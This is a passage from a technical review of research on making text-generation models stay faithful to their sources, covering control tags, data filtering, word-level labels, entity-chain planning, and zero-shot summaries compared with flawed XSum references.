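The gains are modest, and no human judges checked them. GPT-4o marked the training summaries and also produced the G-Eval scores, so a model could score well by avoiding only the errors GPT-4o detects. Unlikelihood training also scores better on AlignScore, which doesn't use GPT-4o. But Huang and colleagues did not test how accurately GPT-4o marked the passages, and the older GPT-4's poor results on patient summaries are a reason to check.

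## Can a model be told how closely to keep to its source?

A model can learn to keep closer to its source on request. Developers tag each training example with how well the source supports the reference, then request the highest level of support when the model generates text. On Wikipedia biographies, this raised the share of faithful sentences from 51% to as much as 76%. The method keeps all the examples that a filter would discard, but filtering has worked about as well or better with larger, pretrained models.

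### How a tag changes what the model learns

The tag, or *control code*, is an extra symbol at the start of the input. Researchers had already used such codes to control the length or tense of a text, which a program can determine from the reference alone. How well the source supports the reference is harder to label because it depends on both texts.

A model trained with tags learns how the references with each tag tend to read. If x is the source and k the tag, an ideally trained model matches the rate of unsupported content among the human references with that tag:

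p(unsupported | x, k) = r(unsupported | x, k)

In the worked example of medical summaries, 60% of the references gave a date that the source lacked. If these are all tagged "unsupported" and the others "supported", an ideal model never gives a date when asked for a supported summary. But if 40% of the dated references are wrongly tagged "supported", that group has 24 dated references for every 40 undated ones, and the model gives a date in 37.5% of the summaries it writes with that tag.

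A filter using the same labels would keep exactly that "supported" group, so in theory tagging and filtering lead to the same behaviour. In practice, a tagged model can learn grammar and vocabulary from the whole dataset, but it also has to learn what the tag means.

### Two ways to score a reference

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, tested tags on WikiBio, the dataset of Wikipedia biographies. She compared two scores, both running from 0 (well supported) to 1. One uses word overlap:

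score = 1 − (distinct reference words that occur in the table ÷ all distinct reference words)

Scoring a reference by the share of its words that don't match the table treats many reasonable inferences as unsupported. One reference reads "ozren nedoklan was a yugoslav footballer and manager". If only his first and last names match the table, six of the eight words count as unsupported, and the score is 0.75. But the table lists his clubs and his years as a manager, so a reader can infer both occupations.

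The other score compares two models of the same design, trained on the same references. One sees the table and the words so far, while the other is a plain language model that sees only the words so far. For a reference of T words,

score = (1 ÷ T) × Σ [ŵₜ ≠ wₜ and p(wₜ | earlier words) > p(wₜ | earlier words, table)]

Here wₜ is the reference's word at position t, and ŵₜ is the word that the model with the table predicts there. The bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A word therefore counts as unsupported if the model with the table predicts a different word and gives the actual word a lower probability than the model without the table does.

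Filippova's example is a reference of the form "first-name last-name is a french writer", with a table that gives the profession but not the nationality. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation:

| Next word | Prediction with the table | Probability with the table | Probability without it | Counts as unsupported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first-name | first-name | 0.95 | 0.001 | No |
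| last-name | last-name | 0.97 | 0.001 | No |
| is | is | 0.90 | 0.92 | No |
| a | a | 0.85 | 0.88 | No |
| french | writer | 0.01 | 0.04 | Yes |
| writer | writer | 0.90 | 0.05 | No |

Given the table, the first model assigns a high probability to "writer" after "a", which leaves little for a nationality. The plain language model spreads its probability over many continuations, including a small amount on "french". Only "french" counts, which is one word in six, so the score is about 0.17. The words "is" and "a" show why the score needs both conditions. The plain model gives them slightly higher probability, but the first model also predicts them correctly, so they don't count.

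One weakness of the method is that the model with the table trains on the same unsupported references. If it learns from them to predict a nationality, it will give "french" a higher probability and the score will not detect the addition. Filippova notes that the contrast is clearer when this model is more faithful. Nedoklan's reference scores zero, which is correct for the two occupations.

She then sorted the training examples by score into five equal groups, gave each group its own tag, and always used the tag of the best-supported group when generating.

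### What the tags achieved on WikiBio

Human raters judged outputs for 200 tables, with three ratings for each:

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 51% | 67% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Word-overlap tag | 76% | 82% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Language-model tag | 66% | 80% | 96% | 4.5 |

Filippova stresses that the language-model tag improved faithfulness without reducing coverage. Text generated with the word-overlap tag looks more faithful, but most of its advantage disappears when "mostly faithful" sentences count as well. Raters often chose that label for plausible inferences, such as calling someone born in Paris French.

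Length may explain part of the remaining difference. Sentences averaged 17.8 tokens with the word-overlap tag and 18.7 with the language-model tag. Filippova suspects that the best word-overlap tag went largely to the shortest references, so that the model learned to write short sentences when given that tag. A shorter sentence has less room for unsupported details, but it also covers less of the table.

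She also trained a model on only the best-supported fifth of the data, as judged by word overlap. BLEU fell from 41.0 to 31.9, and recall on PARENT, which checks outputs against the table, fell from 42.0 to 37.7. PARENT precision barely rose, from 75.9 to 76.3, while the model with the word-overlap tag reached 79.5. The tag therefore improved precision more than the filter did. She did not compare the filtered model with one trained on a random fifth, so some of the filter's poor result may reflect having about 117,000 training pairs instead of 583,000. The model was also small and had no pretraining, so it had to learn to write English from this data alone.

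### Tags against filters in pretrained models

Pretrained models need fewer examples to write fluently, which weakens the case for keeping bad ones. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* gives some evidence of this. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues tagged each reply in Wizard of Wikipedia by whether it used first-person words such as "I", the share of its words that came from the snippet (low, medium or high), and whether an entailment classifier classed it as supported by the snippet.

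They also tried *resampling*, which generates up to ten replies and stops at the first one that passes all three checks. Three people rated 100 replies by each version of T5, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version of T5 | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Resampling only | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Tags only | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Tags and resampling | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

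Tags improved faithfulness more than resampling did, perhaps because ten attempts by an untagged model may not include a single acceptable reply. The gain came with more copying, which one of the tags directly requests. The share of words taken from the snippet rose from 64% to 84%, and relevance fell slightly. (In the later audit of dialogue models, linguists found 42% of a tagged model's replies uncooperative.)

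Copying also does not guarantee a correct answer. One snippet credits the idea for the George Foreman grill to Michael Boehm. When asked whether Foreman had invented it himself, a tagged GPT-2 answered "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Nearly all the content comes from the snippet, but the answer is wrong. The untagged model made the same mistake.

An appendix to the paper reports a filter based on the same three checks, which kept about 12,000 of the 73,571 training replies. On topics that also appeared in training, the entailment classifier classified 91.9% of the filtered model's replies as entailed, compared with 89.0% of the tagged model's and 45.1% of the untagged model's. The filter matched the tags with about a sixth of the data, but the same classifier was also used to select that data, and people did not rate the filtered model. The tagged model is more flexible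 because a developer can also ask it for a chattier style.

Aharoni and colleagues made the largest comparison, with a 14-billion-parameter model and their BBC articles in 45 languages. They used their entailment classifier's labels either to filter the data or to tag it. For each method they tested two versions, saved at the points in training where ROUGE or the entailment score was highest. Bilingual judges then read summaries of 100 articles per language:

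| Training | Version with the highest | Fully supported | Good summary | Length relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no tags | ROUGE | 44% | 37% | 0.93 |
| All data, no tags | Entailment score | 47% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 46% | 39% | 0.89 |
| Filtered | Entailment score | 52% | 45% | 0.87 |
| Tagged | ROUGE | 49% | 41% | 1.00 |
| Tagged | Entailment score | 47% | 40% | 0.81 |
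| BBC references | – | 31% | 27% | 1.00 |

The best filtered model beat every other model by a statistically significant margin. Tagging did better than filtering only among the model versions chosen by ROUGE, and there the tagged model also wrote longer summaries. Shorter summaries were not always more faithful, since the shortest came from a tagged model that was no more faithful than an untagged one.

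The automatic results give weaker support for tags. The average entailment score was 64.4 for the untagged model chosen by ROUGE and 72.2 for the tagged one. But a model trained on a random selection of pairs, as many as the filter kept, reached 69.6, so training on less data matched most of the gain seen with tags.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that tags may be more sensitive than filtering to the classifier's mistakes, because the mislabelled examples stay in the data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a filter also keeps the unsupported references that the classifier wrongly accepts. Their results by language support the suggestion only slightly. The best filtered model's lead in entailment score was 4.4 points in languages for which the classifier had training examples and 5.4 points in the others, where the classifier presumably makes more mistakes.

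### When even the best group is poorly supported

Tags based on equal groups are relative, so asking a model for the best group helps only if the references in that group are well supported by their sources. Human judges have found roughly a third of WikiBio's references free of unsupported content, which is enough to fill the best fifth. Property advertisements are a harder case. In *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text*, Hashem, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models to describe houses in Melbourne from lists of linked facts, using estate agents' advertisements as references. One advertisement mentions "Exceptional Modern Elegance" and a short walk to a medical centre, neither of which is in the data.

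The advertisements were divided into three equal groups by BARTScore, and each group was given its own tag. Tags alone raised the score on FactCC, a separate consistency classifier, from 49.5 to 53.0. Contrastive learning trains the model to represent an advertisement as similar to a paraphrase of itself and different from advertisements for other houses. It raised the score to 63.0 on its own and only to 63.6 with tags added. On a cleaner dataset drawn from Wikipedia, tags alone did slightly better than contrastive learning alone (82.0 against 81.5). This pattern would make sense if even the highest-scoring third of the advertisements contained a lot of sales talk.

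### Labelling single words

A single tag also marks every part of a reference as equally doubtful, even when most of it is sound. The WikiBio reference for Kian Emadi calls him a British track cyclist born on 29 July 1992. The table supports his name and sport, but not his nationality or date of birth. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) therefore labelled individual words.

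Their program gives a noun, adjective or number a full score if it occurs in the table, and a partial score if it often accompanies a similar table entry elsewhere in the data. It then averages the scores within each short statement, so that "29", "july" and "1992" receive the same label. In a test on 300 sentences labelled by humans, 80.6% of the words it flagged were unsupported, but it found only 59.8% of all unsupported words.

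The model has three decoders, the parts that produce the words, running side by side. One specializes in supported content, one in unsupported content and one in fluency. At each step, the model combines their internal states in a weighted sum:

combined state = a × content + b × hallucination + c × fluency

During training, the weights (a, b, c) are (0.5, 0, 0.5) for a supported word and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for an unsupported one. Unlike masking, this lets the model learn from every word, while the content decoder learns only from supported ones. At generation time, the user sets the weights. With the hallucination decoder switched off, the model scored 80.4 for precision and 45.0 for recall on the PARENT metric. Giving that decoder a weight of 0.1 lowered precision to 79.0 but raised recall to 46.4, and Rebuffel and colleagues chose this setting.

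On WikiBio, judges rated 76.6% of the outputs factual, and the outputs covered an average of 4.46 table cells. A simpler model, trained on references with the flagged words deleted, produced more factual outputs (86.1%) but covered only 4.07 cells and tended to write cut-off sentences.

The difference between word labels and whole-example tags was larger on ToTTo. Rebuffel and colleagues trained on its original Wikipedia sentences, before annotators removed the unsupported parts. Judges found 55.9% of the word-level model's outputs free of factual errors, compared with 32.4% for a model with Filippova's word-overlap score as its tag and 20.6% for an untagged one. The tagged model often copied table entries without forming a sentence. For an electronic component, it wrote "Output voltage range 1.25 - 37 - 37." It had seen too few training sentences with the best score to learn what a supported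 sentence looks like. The percentages suggest that judges saw only about 34 outputs per model, so the human results are rough.

### Editing a plan before the summary

Tags and decoder weights leave the choice of facts to the model. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, make that choice visible before the model writes the summary. They prefix each reference with a list of its names, dates and numbers, in order of appearance. The model learns to write this list, called an *entity chain*, and then to write the summary from the chain and the article. At generation time, a program can delete any item that is not in the article, and the model writes the summary from the article and the shortened chain.

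For a football story, the model planned "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two" and wrote that Walsall had signed the Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. The article supported neither "Liam" nor "two". After the program deleted them from the plan, the model wrote that Walsall had signed "Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer".

The edit removed a wrong first name (he is Luke in the journalist's reference), but it also removed a contract length that matched the reference. The model still added "free transfer", which the edit did not prevent because the phrase contains no name, date or number. The same kind of model, trained on filtered data, ended its summary with "for an undisclosed fee". The two endings contradict each other, so at least one must be invented.

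Narayan and colleagues had three people rate summaries of 100 XSum articles on a scale of 1 to 5. For half of the articles, every listed item in the reference also appeared in the article. Filtering means training on only the 62,700 of 204,000 pairs that met this condition.

| Training and generation | Faithfulness, references with outside items | Faithfulness, references without outside items |
|---|---|---|
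| All data | 3.31 | 4.13 |
| All data, chain edited | 3.53 | 4.09 |
| Filtered data | 3.55 | 4.19 |
| Filtered data, chain edited | 3.85 | 4.41 |

Planning alone does not make a model faithful, because the model learns to plan from references that contain items that are not in the source. On the harder articles, editing the chain helped about as much as filtering, and doing both gave the highest score. That score was significantly better than that of the model trained on all the data with its chain unedited, but not significantly better than the score from either method alone. On the easier articles, none of the differences was significant.

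The summary can also stray from its plan. On the harder articles, editing the plan raised the share of the summary's names, dates and numbers that appeared in the article from 36% to 75%, so a quarter were still not in the article. A program could enforce the plan more strictly during generation, which Narayan and colleagues leave to future work.

### Tags and instructions in large language models

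Users can now ask a language model in plain words, without a special tag, to rely on the supplied documents. How well this works depends on the model. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave several 2024 models carefully designed prompts and documents that contained enough information to answer each question. An automatic checker found support for 82.3% of GPT-4o's statements, compared with 75.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 52.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

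Examples in the prompt can work against the instruction. Hashem and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to write advertisements from their house data. With no examples, 26.7% of the facts in its output were unsupported, compared with 34.6% when the prompt included three real advertisements. The evidence is weak, because ChatGPT counted the facts itself, in only 50 cases, and scores from FactCC, a measure of factual consistency, rose slightly with the examples.

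Huang, Feng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with two tags, one for faithful answers and one for unfaithful ones. To produce unfaithful answers, they switched off 100 of the model's *retrieval heads*, components that copy information from the input. The errors that resulted resembled the model's natural ones. Both tags then play a part in generation. For each possible next word, the method combines the scores under the two tags, before the model turns them into probabilities:

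combined score = 1.2 × score with the faithful tag − 0.2 × score with the unfaithful tag

A word that scores 5 under both tags stays at 5, but one that scores 5 under the faithful tag and 8 under the unfaithful tag drops to 4.4. The method thus uses what the model has learned about unfaithful text to steer it away from words that score higher under the unfaithful tag.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of supported statements rose from 73.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.4%, about the same as GPT-4o. The tags and the combined scores together produced this gain. On some questions, however, the model included a smaller share of the reference answers' claims. On a set from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", that share fell from 47.9% to 42.1%, while supported statements rose from 73.3% to 82.5%.

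Other recent methods use judgements of whether the source supports a text to reward or rank the model's outputs, instead of tagging its inputs. *SCOPE* reports that older remedies for hallucination give mixed results with recent language models. It uses automatically constructed pairs of examples to train a model to prefer more faithful outputs, and both human judges and automatic metrics found an improvement. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They train on synthetic questions with short answers that a program can check, so they need no human labels, and they report better faithfulness on 11 tasks.

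Rewards, like tags, can apply to a whole answer or to parts of it. A low reward for a whole answer does not show which words caused it. *BALTO* (2026) describes a shift from whole-answer rewards to judgements of single claims and facts, and proposes rewards for individual tokens. It argues that several earlier methods described as token-level still depend on a judgement of the whole response.

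## Why did readers prefer zero-shot summaries to the human references?

Readers preferred zero-shot summaries, which a model writes from an instruction alone, largely because the references summarized their articles poorly. In one study, readers judged XSum's references faithful 37% of the time, compared with 97% for summaries by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When researchers paid freelance writers to summarize articles from the same datasets, readers liked the human and model summaries about equally.

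Zero-shot models offer a natural experiment on divergence because they can summarize without fine-tuning on these references. However, they may still have learned from the same news pages, since they are trained on large amounts of web text. The exact training data of the GPT-3 versions in these studies is unknown.

### A choice between three models

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared an instruction-following GPT-3 with two models trained on the references, BRIO and T0. BRIO, which then had the best results on CNN/DM and XSum, has a separate version for each. T0 was trained on many tasks, including the standard summarization datasets. To avoid articles that might be in GPT-3's training data, the researchers collected 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles published between March and June 2022. They asked GPT-3 for three sentences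 on each CNN article and one on each BBC article.

Three crowdworkers read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers did not define a good summary. They asked people which ones they would like to see while browsing the web, but also told them to check the facts and mark down errors. These are the percentages of articles for which a majority chose each model:

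| Model | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |

People who voted BRIO's BBC summaries the worst often said the summaries contained misleading or incorrect information, as one would expect after training on XSum. T0 was also trained on XSum but did better, perhaps because its training on other tasks diluted the effect. On CNN articles, people complained that T0's summaries were short and included irrelevant details such as long quotes.

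BRIO's poor result on BBC articles has another cause. It was trained on articles without their opening sentence, and when it received complete articles, about 30% of its outputs were useless, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers replaced these with another of BRIO's candidate summaries or, if none was better, removed the article's first sentence and tried again. Removing the sentence often led to factual errors. Some of the errors that readers disliked may therefore have come from this missing information, in addition to any tendency to invent details.

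Length may have mattered too. GPT-3's BBC summaries averaged 28 words, compared with 20 for the other two models. Tastes also varied, and the three readers unanimously chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles.

### Rating the references themselves

Unlike Goyal and colleagues, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) showed readers the references in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They took 100 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum, and had three crowdworkers rate every summary as faithful or not and score its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. They tested ten language models and two fine-tuned models, BRIO and PEGASUS. The largest instruction-tuned model, Instruct Davinci, appears to be the one Goyal and colleagues studied.

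| Author of the summaries | Faithful: CNN/DM | XSum | Coherence: CNN/DM | XSum | Relevance: CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci, zero-shot | 0.99 | 0.97 | 4.15 | 4.41 | 4.60 | 4.28 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 0.58 | 3.94 | 4.68 | 4.40 | 3.89 |
| PEGASUS | 0.97 | 0.57 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 4.38 | 3.85 |
| Original references | 0.84 | 0.37 | 3.20 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 3.00 |

The human references ranked last on every measure, even below models trained on them. WikiBio's references had similarly ranked below a trained model. The references in the two summarization datasets had different faults. XSum's were fairly coherent, and their main faults were unsupported content and low relevance.

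The greater weakness of the CNN/DM references was poor coherence. One consists of separate bullet points that read badly as a paragraph. It begins "Rare tote is so exclusive that it can't even be brought in store" and names the brand, Hermes, only at the end. Divergence therefore explains much more of the preference on XSum than on CNN/DM.

The 0.37 rating for XSum's references also depends on which text the raters saw. They seem to have judged each reference against the dataset's version of the article, which omits the opening sentence. The complete article would have supported every reference, because the reference was its opening sentence. The low rating describes the training pairs fairly but is weak evidence about the BBC's accuracy.

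### Summaries written to order

To find out how well people can summarize, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers who had experience writing blog posts, landing pages or product descriptions. Three of them summarized each of 100 articles, half from each dataset, for $4 a summary. They were asked to write about 50 words, as if for a newsletter that keeps readers up to date. For XSum, they received the complete articles.

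Crowdworkers rated 100 of the freelancers' summaries and judged 93% of them faithful, compared with 64% of the original references and 98% of Instruct Davinci's summaries across both datasets. The freelancers' summaries also scored much higher than the references for coherence (4.39 against 3.59) and relevance (4.26 against 3.45). People can evidently write faithful summaries when that is the task. However, the freelancers had more text to work from, more space than an XSum reference allows, and different instructions, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

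The researchers then had six people compare 100 pairs of summaries of similar length, with one by a freelancer and one by Instruct Davinci in each pair. Overall, the raters preferred the freelancers' and the model's summaries equally often. Their agreement was only 0.07, where 0 is chance, so their choices seem to have been largely personal taste.

Instruct Davinci's summaries copied more of the article's wording than the freelancers' did. About 92% of the words in the model's summaries came from the article, and the average copied passage was 12 words long, compared with 81% and two words for the freelancers. One of the six judges had also worked as a writer and reworded heavily, yet preferred the model's more literal summaries 57% of the time. People evidently don't always prefer to read the kind of summary they write, which matters when developers train models on readers' choices.

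### Why ROUGE ranked the preferred summaries lower

If a developer had relied on ROUGE, GPT-3 would have looked like a failure. Goyal and colleagues scored summaries of 500 test articles from each of four datasets with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order:

| Test articles | BRIO | PEGASUS | T0 | GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
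| CNN | 31.4 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| Daily Mail | 39.2 | 36.7 | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| XSum | 41.0 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 20.6 |
| Newsroom | – | 35.7 | 21.4 | 22.2 |

T0's results suggest this is because ROUGE gives models higher scores for matching the style of a particular set of references. T0 had trained on references from every dataset here except Newsroom, the only one where GPT-3 outscored it.

A trained model learns to reproduce unsupported details, but these probably account for only a small part of the 20-point gap on XSum. The "2016" in the 12-word BBC reference about Zac Goldsmith is one such detail. ROUGE-L combines precision (the share of the output's words that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the output covers), using the same final formula as PARENT.

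An output that matches the reference but omits "2016" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 11/12, so it scores 0.957. With "2016" it scores 1, and with a wrong year it scores 0.917. Omitting the year therefore lowers the score by about four points out of 100, and guessing gives a better average score than omitting it only if the guess is right at least 48% of the time. Differences in wording and length usually lower a summary's score much more.

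The experiment in which Harary and colleagues steered Llama 3 models away from unsupported words gives an idea of the size of the penalty. While a model writes, their method uses a small classifier to estimate the probability p that the article supports the text so far plus each possible next word. If p is below 0.5, the method lowers the word's score:

new score = old score + λ × log(p ÷ (1 − p))

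Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their example, the model was about to call a former goalkeeper "Jeremy", and the penalty steered it to "Nicky", the name in the article. These are the results on XSum:

| Llama 3 model | Supported sentences: before | After | ROUGE-L: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7% | 74.8% | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% | 14.3 | 14.1 |
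| 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% | 14.9 | 14.5 |

The drop in ROUGE-L, which they attribute to XSum's references, is less than one point for every model, and for the middle model it barely exceeds the margin of error. But these models were not trained on the references, so few of the details they added would have matched those the journalists added. The drop could be larger for a model fine-tuned on XSum.

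Better references make ROUGE more useful. Zhang and colleagues correlated ROUGE-L's ranking of the models with human rankings. For faithfulness, the correlation was 0.54 on CNN/DM but −0.27 on XSum, where models with higher ROUGE scores tended to be less faithful. When they replaced XSum's references with the freelancers' summaries, the correlation became clearly positive.

Metrics that check a summary against the article instead of a reference also had problems. On CNN articles, GPT-3 scored lower than BRIO on the entailment-based metric DAE (0.67 against 0.76), although Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries. They point out that some of these metrics, including DAE, were trained on references as examples of supported text, and that copied text tends to score higher on these metrics. On XSum, where GPT-3 copied more than BRIO, its DAE score was far higher (0.64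 against 0.30).

### How much was due to the references?

The most direct evidence comes from showing references to a model that had been working without them. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on both datasets, first with only an instruction and then with five articles and their references in the prompt. These are the shares of judgements that were "faithful":

| Model | CNN/DM: no examples | Five examples | XSum: no examples | Five examples |
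|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Instruct Curie | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Instruct Ada | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Adding five XSum references to the prompt made every model's summaries less faithful, and Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell by 20 points. The model's size and earlier training stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. Its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83, which suggests it had learned from the references both to imitate the polished style of BBC opening sentences and to add unsupported details.

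Examples in a prompt can also do harm simply because models borrow from them. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) found that models given an example text in the prompt used names from it in descriptions of unrelated data. But the instruction-tuned models lost no more than four points on CNN/DM, so borrowing is unlikely to explain most of the drop on XSum. Prompting with five of the freelancers' summaries would have shown whether faithful examples avoid the problem, but Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

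Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret, because BRIO and GPT-3 differ in much more than their use of the references. Size doesn't seem to be the main factor. Instruct Ada, which probably has only 350 million parameters, was less faithful than the two fine-tuned models on CNN/DM (0.88 against 0.94 and 0.97) but much more faithful on XSum (0.81 against 0.58 and 0.57), where the references are badly supported.

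Copying may explain part of that contrast. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, about 16% of the words in GPT-3's summaries of both CNN and BBC articles did not appear in the article. For BRIO, the share rose from 12% on CNN to 25% on the BBC, because it had learned to reword from training on XSum.

Instruction tuning mattered. Without it, the largest GPT-3 often ignored the request, and it made unfaithful claims even though it had not been fine-tuned on the references. Its summary of the story about the Hermes bag wrongly called the bag the most expensive handbag in the world, then added a question, "What is the main idea of the article?" Zhang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning could help through better example summaries, training on people's preferences, or training on many tasks. They could not separate these explanations, and they leave open whether a model fine-tuned on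 good references would do just as well.

Readers may also have preferred summaries for their style rather than for how well the source supported them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports that people's overall preferences under-represent factuality, and that how assertive a text sounds affects how many factual errors they perceive in it. This is a serious concern for the votes Goyal and colleagues collected, which combined everything readers cared about. It is less serious for Zhang and colleagues' separate faithfulness ratings, though a confident style could have influenced those too.

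The results also depend on what the summaries are checked against. When automatic tools could check claims against outside knowledge, Liu and colleagues found that human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than those by recent models. They argue that earlier studies favoured models by counting anything missing from the source as a hallucination. Some of the XSum references that readers rejected would probably have passed if the readers could have looked up the journalist's additions.

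### Unsupported content without the references

Models also add unsupported content on tasks for which they have never seen a reference. Kasner and Dušek collected new data on weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and facts from Wikidata, for which no reference texts existed. They asked three open models with 7 billion parameters each, plus GPT-3.5, to describe 500 of these inputs, and stressed accuracy in the prompt. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 separately marked the errors. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one error, with the crowdworkers' figure first:

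| Model | Contradicts the data | Can't be checked against the data | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 53% / 80% | 57% / 45% | 86% / 94% |
| Mistral | 54% / 80% | 50% / 32% | 81% / 93% |
| Zephyr | 47% / 78% | 42% / 25% | 76% / 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% / 65% | 29% / 20% | 61% / 76% |

The middle column corresponds roughly to extrinsic hallucination. Kasner and Dušek's example is the claim that the Nokia 3310 "is produced in Finland", where the data lists only the phone's colours and display size. Such additions were most prominent for the Wikidata facts, the simplest inputs, where crowdworkers marked an average of 1.01 uncheckable claims per output and only 0.11 contradictions. This may be because a few facts give a model little to write about.

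The exact rates are uncertain because people and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of all words as errors but agreed on only 6%. Even so, both found uncheckable claims in more than 19% of every model's outputs, so fine-tuning on a task's divergent references can't be the only cause of extrinsic content. Such content could still come from other training data, including the instruction data.

Capable models add much less unsupported information to news summaries. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models summarize 1,278 CNN/DM articles, then used GPT-3.5 to split each summary into individual facts and check them against the article. The share of unsupported facts was 2% for GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 3 model, 3% for GPT-4, 9% for OLMo 7B and as high as 70% for Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. The checker's labels matched human labels on 91 of 100 facts, so it isn't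 precise enough to rank models that differ by a point or two. GPT-3.5 also checked its own summaries.

The researchers also read 100 of the unsupported statements by the better models. Of these, 83 misrepresented information in the article (intrinsic errors) and 17 added information from outside it (extrinsic errors). OLMo 7B produced 11 of the 17. In the 2020 study of XSum, by contrast, every system's summaries contained extrinsic errors more than three times as often as intrinsic ones.

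We would expect this reversal if the older models had learned from the references to add information, while misreadings had other causes. But CNN/DM leads models to add less information than XSum does, so the comparison exaggerates the change. When the same researchers studied simplified Wikipedia text instead of summaries, 49 of 100 unsupported statements by the better models involved inserted information.

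### Rates for recent models

On harder material, recent models still produce a fair amount of unsupported content. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, ranks models by their summaries of more than 7,700 texts, from news stories to technical manuals. It instructs each model to use only the passage, infer nothing and ignore its own knowledge. A classifier then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Declining to write a summary doesn't count against a model.

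When Vectara introduced this version of the test in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several stronger models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. This version had more long and complex texts than the previous one, and rates were higher on those, so the figures don't mean that models had become less faithful.

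A second Vectara leaderboard uses a language model as the judge and shows it examples of hallucinations that people have marked. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the researchers developed it because existing detection methods have limitations. The leaderboard covers summarization, question answering and data-to-text generation. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

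None of these models needed fine-tuning on a summarization dataset to write its summaries, and Vectara's instructions forbid outside knowledge. Many of the remaining errors could still be misreadings of the source rather than additions to it, since Vectara's headline rate counts both together.

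## Does the same happen when instruction data goes beyond the supplied documents?

It probably does. The main evidence comes from ClimateGPT, a language model that answers questions about climate change from retrieved passages. In the largest group of training answers with passages attached, the passages supported only 43% of the claims. When researchers retrained a small version of the model without most examples of this kind, the share of supported claims in its output rose from 30% to 57%. But some of the removed examples had a different fault, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Other studies have found that instruction data can weaken a model's use of documents even when the documents fully support the answers, or when the data contains no documents.

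### How developers make grounded examples

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it on *instruction data*, which pairs prompts with good answers. The answer plays the same role as a reference summary.

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. ClimateGPT, for example, receives five passages of 115 tokens each as its source. To teach a model to use such passages, developers include *grounded* examples in its training data, each with a question, some passages and an answer.

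The safest way to make an example whose answer stays within its supplied passages would be to choose the passages first and ask someone to answer from them. *ClimateGPT* (Thulke, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a different order. Climate scientists wrote answers and then copied out a few relevant paragraphs from a scientific source. A team of 99 non-experts wrote most of the climate examples, working mainly from government websites and summaries of scientific reports. They recorded each source's web address but not the text they had used. The developers worried that annotators who had to save the text would restrict themselves to it, and that the extra work would reduce the amount of data.

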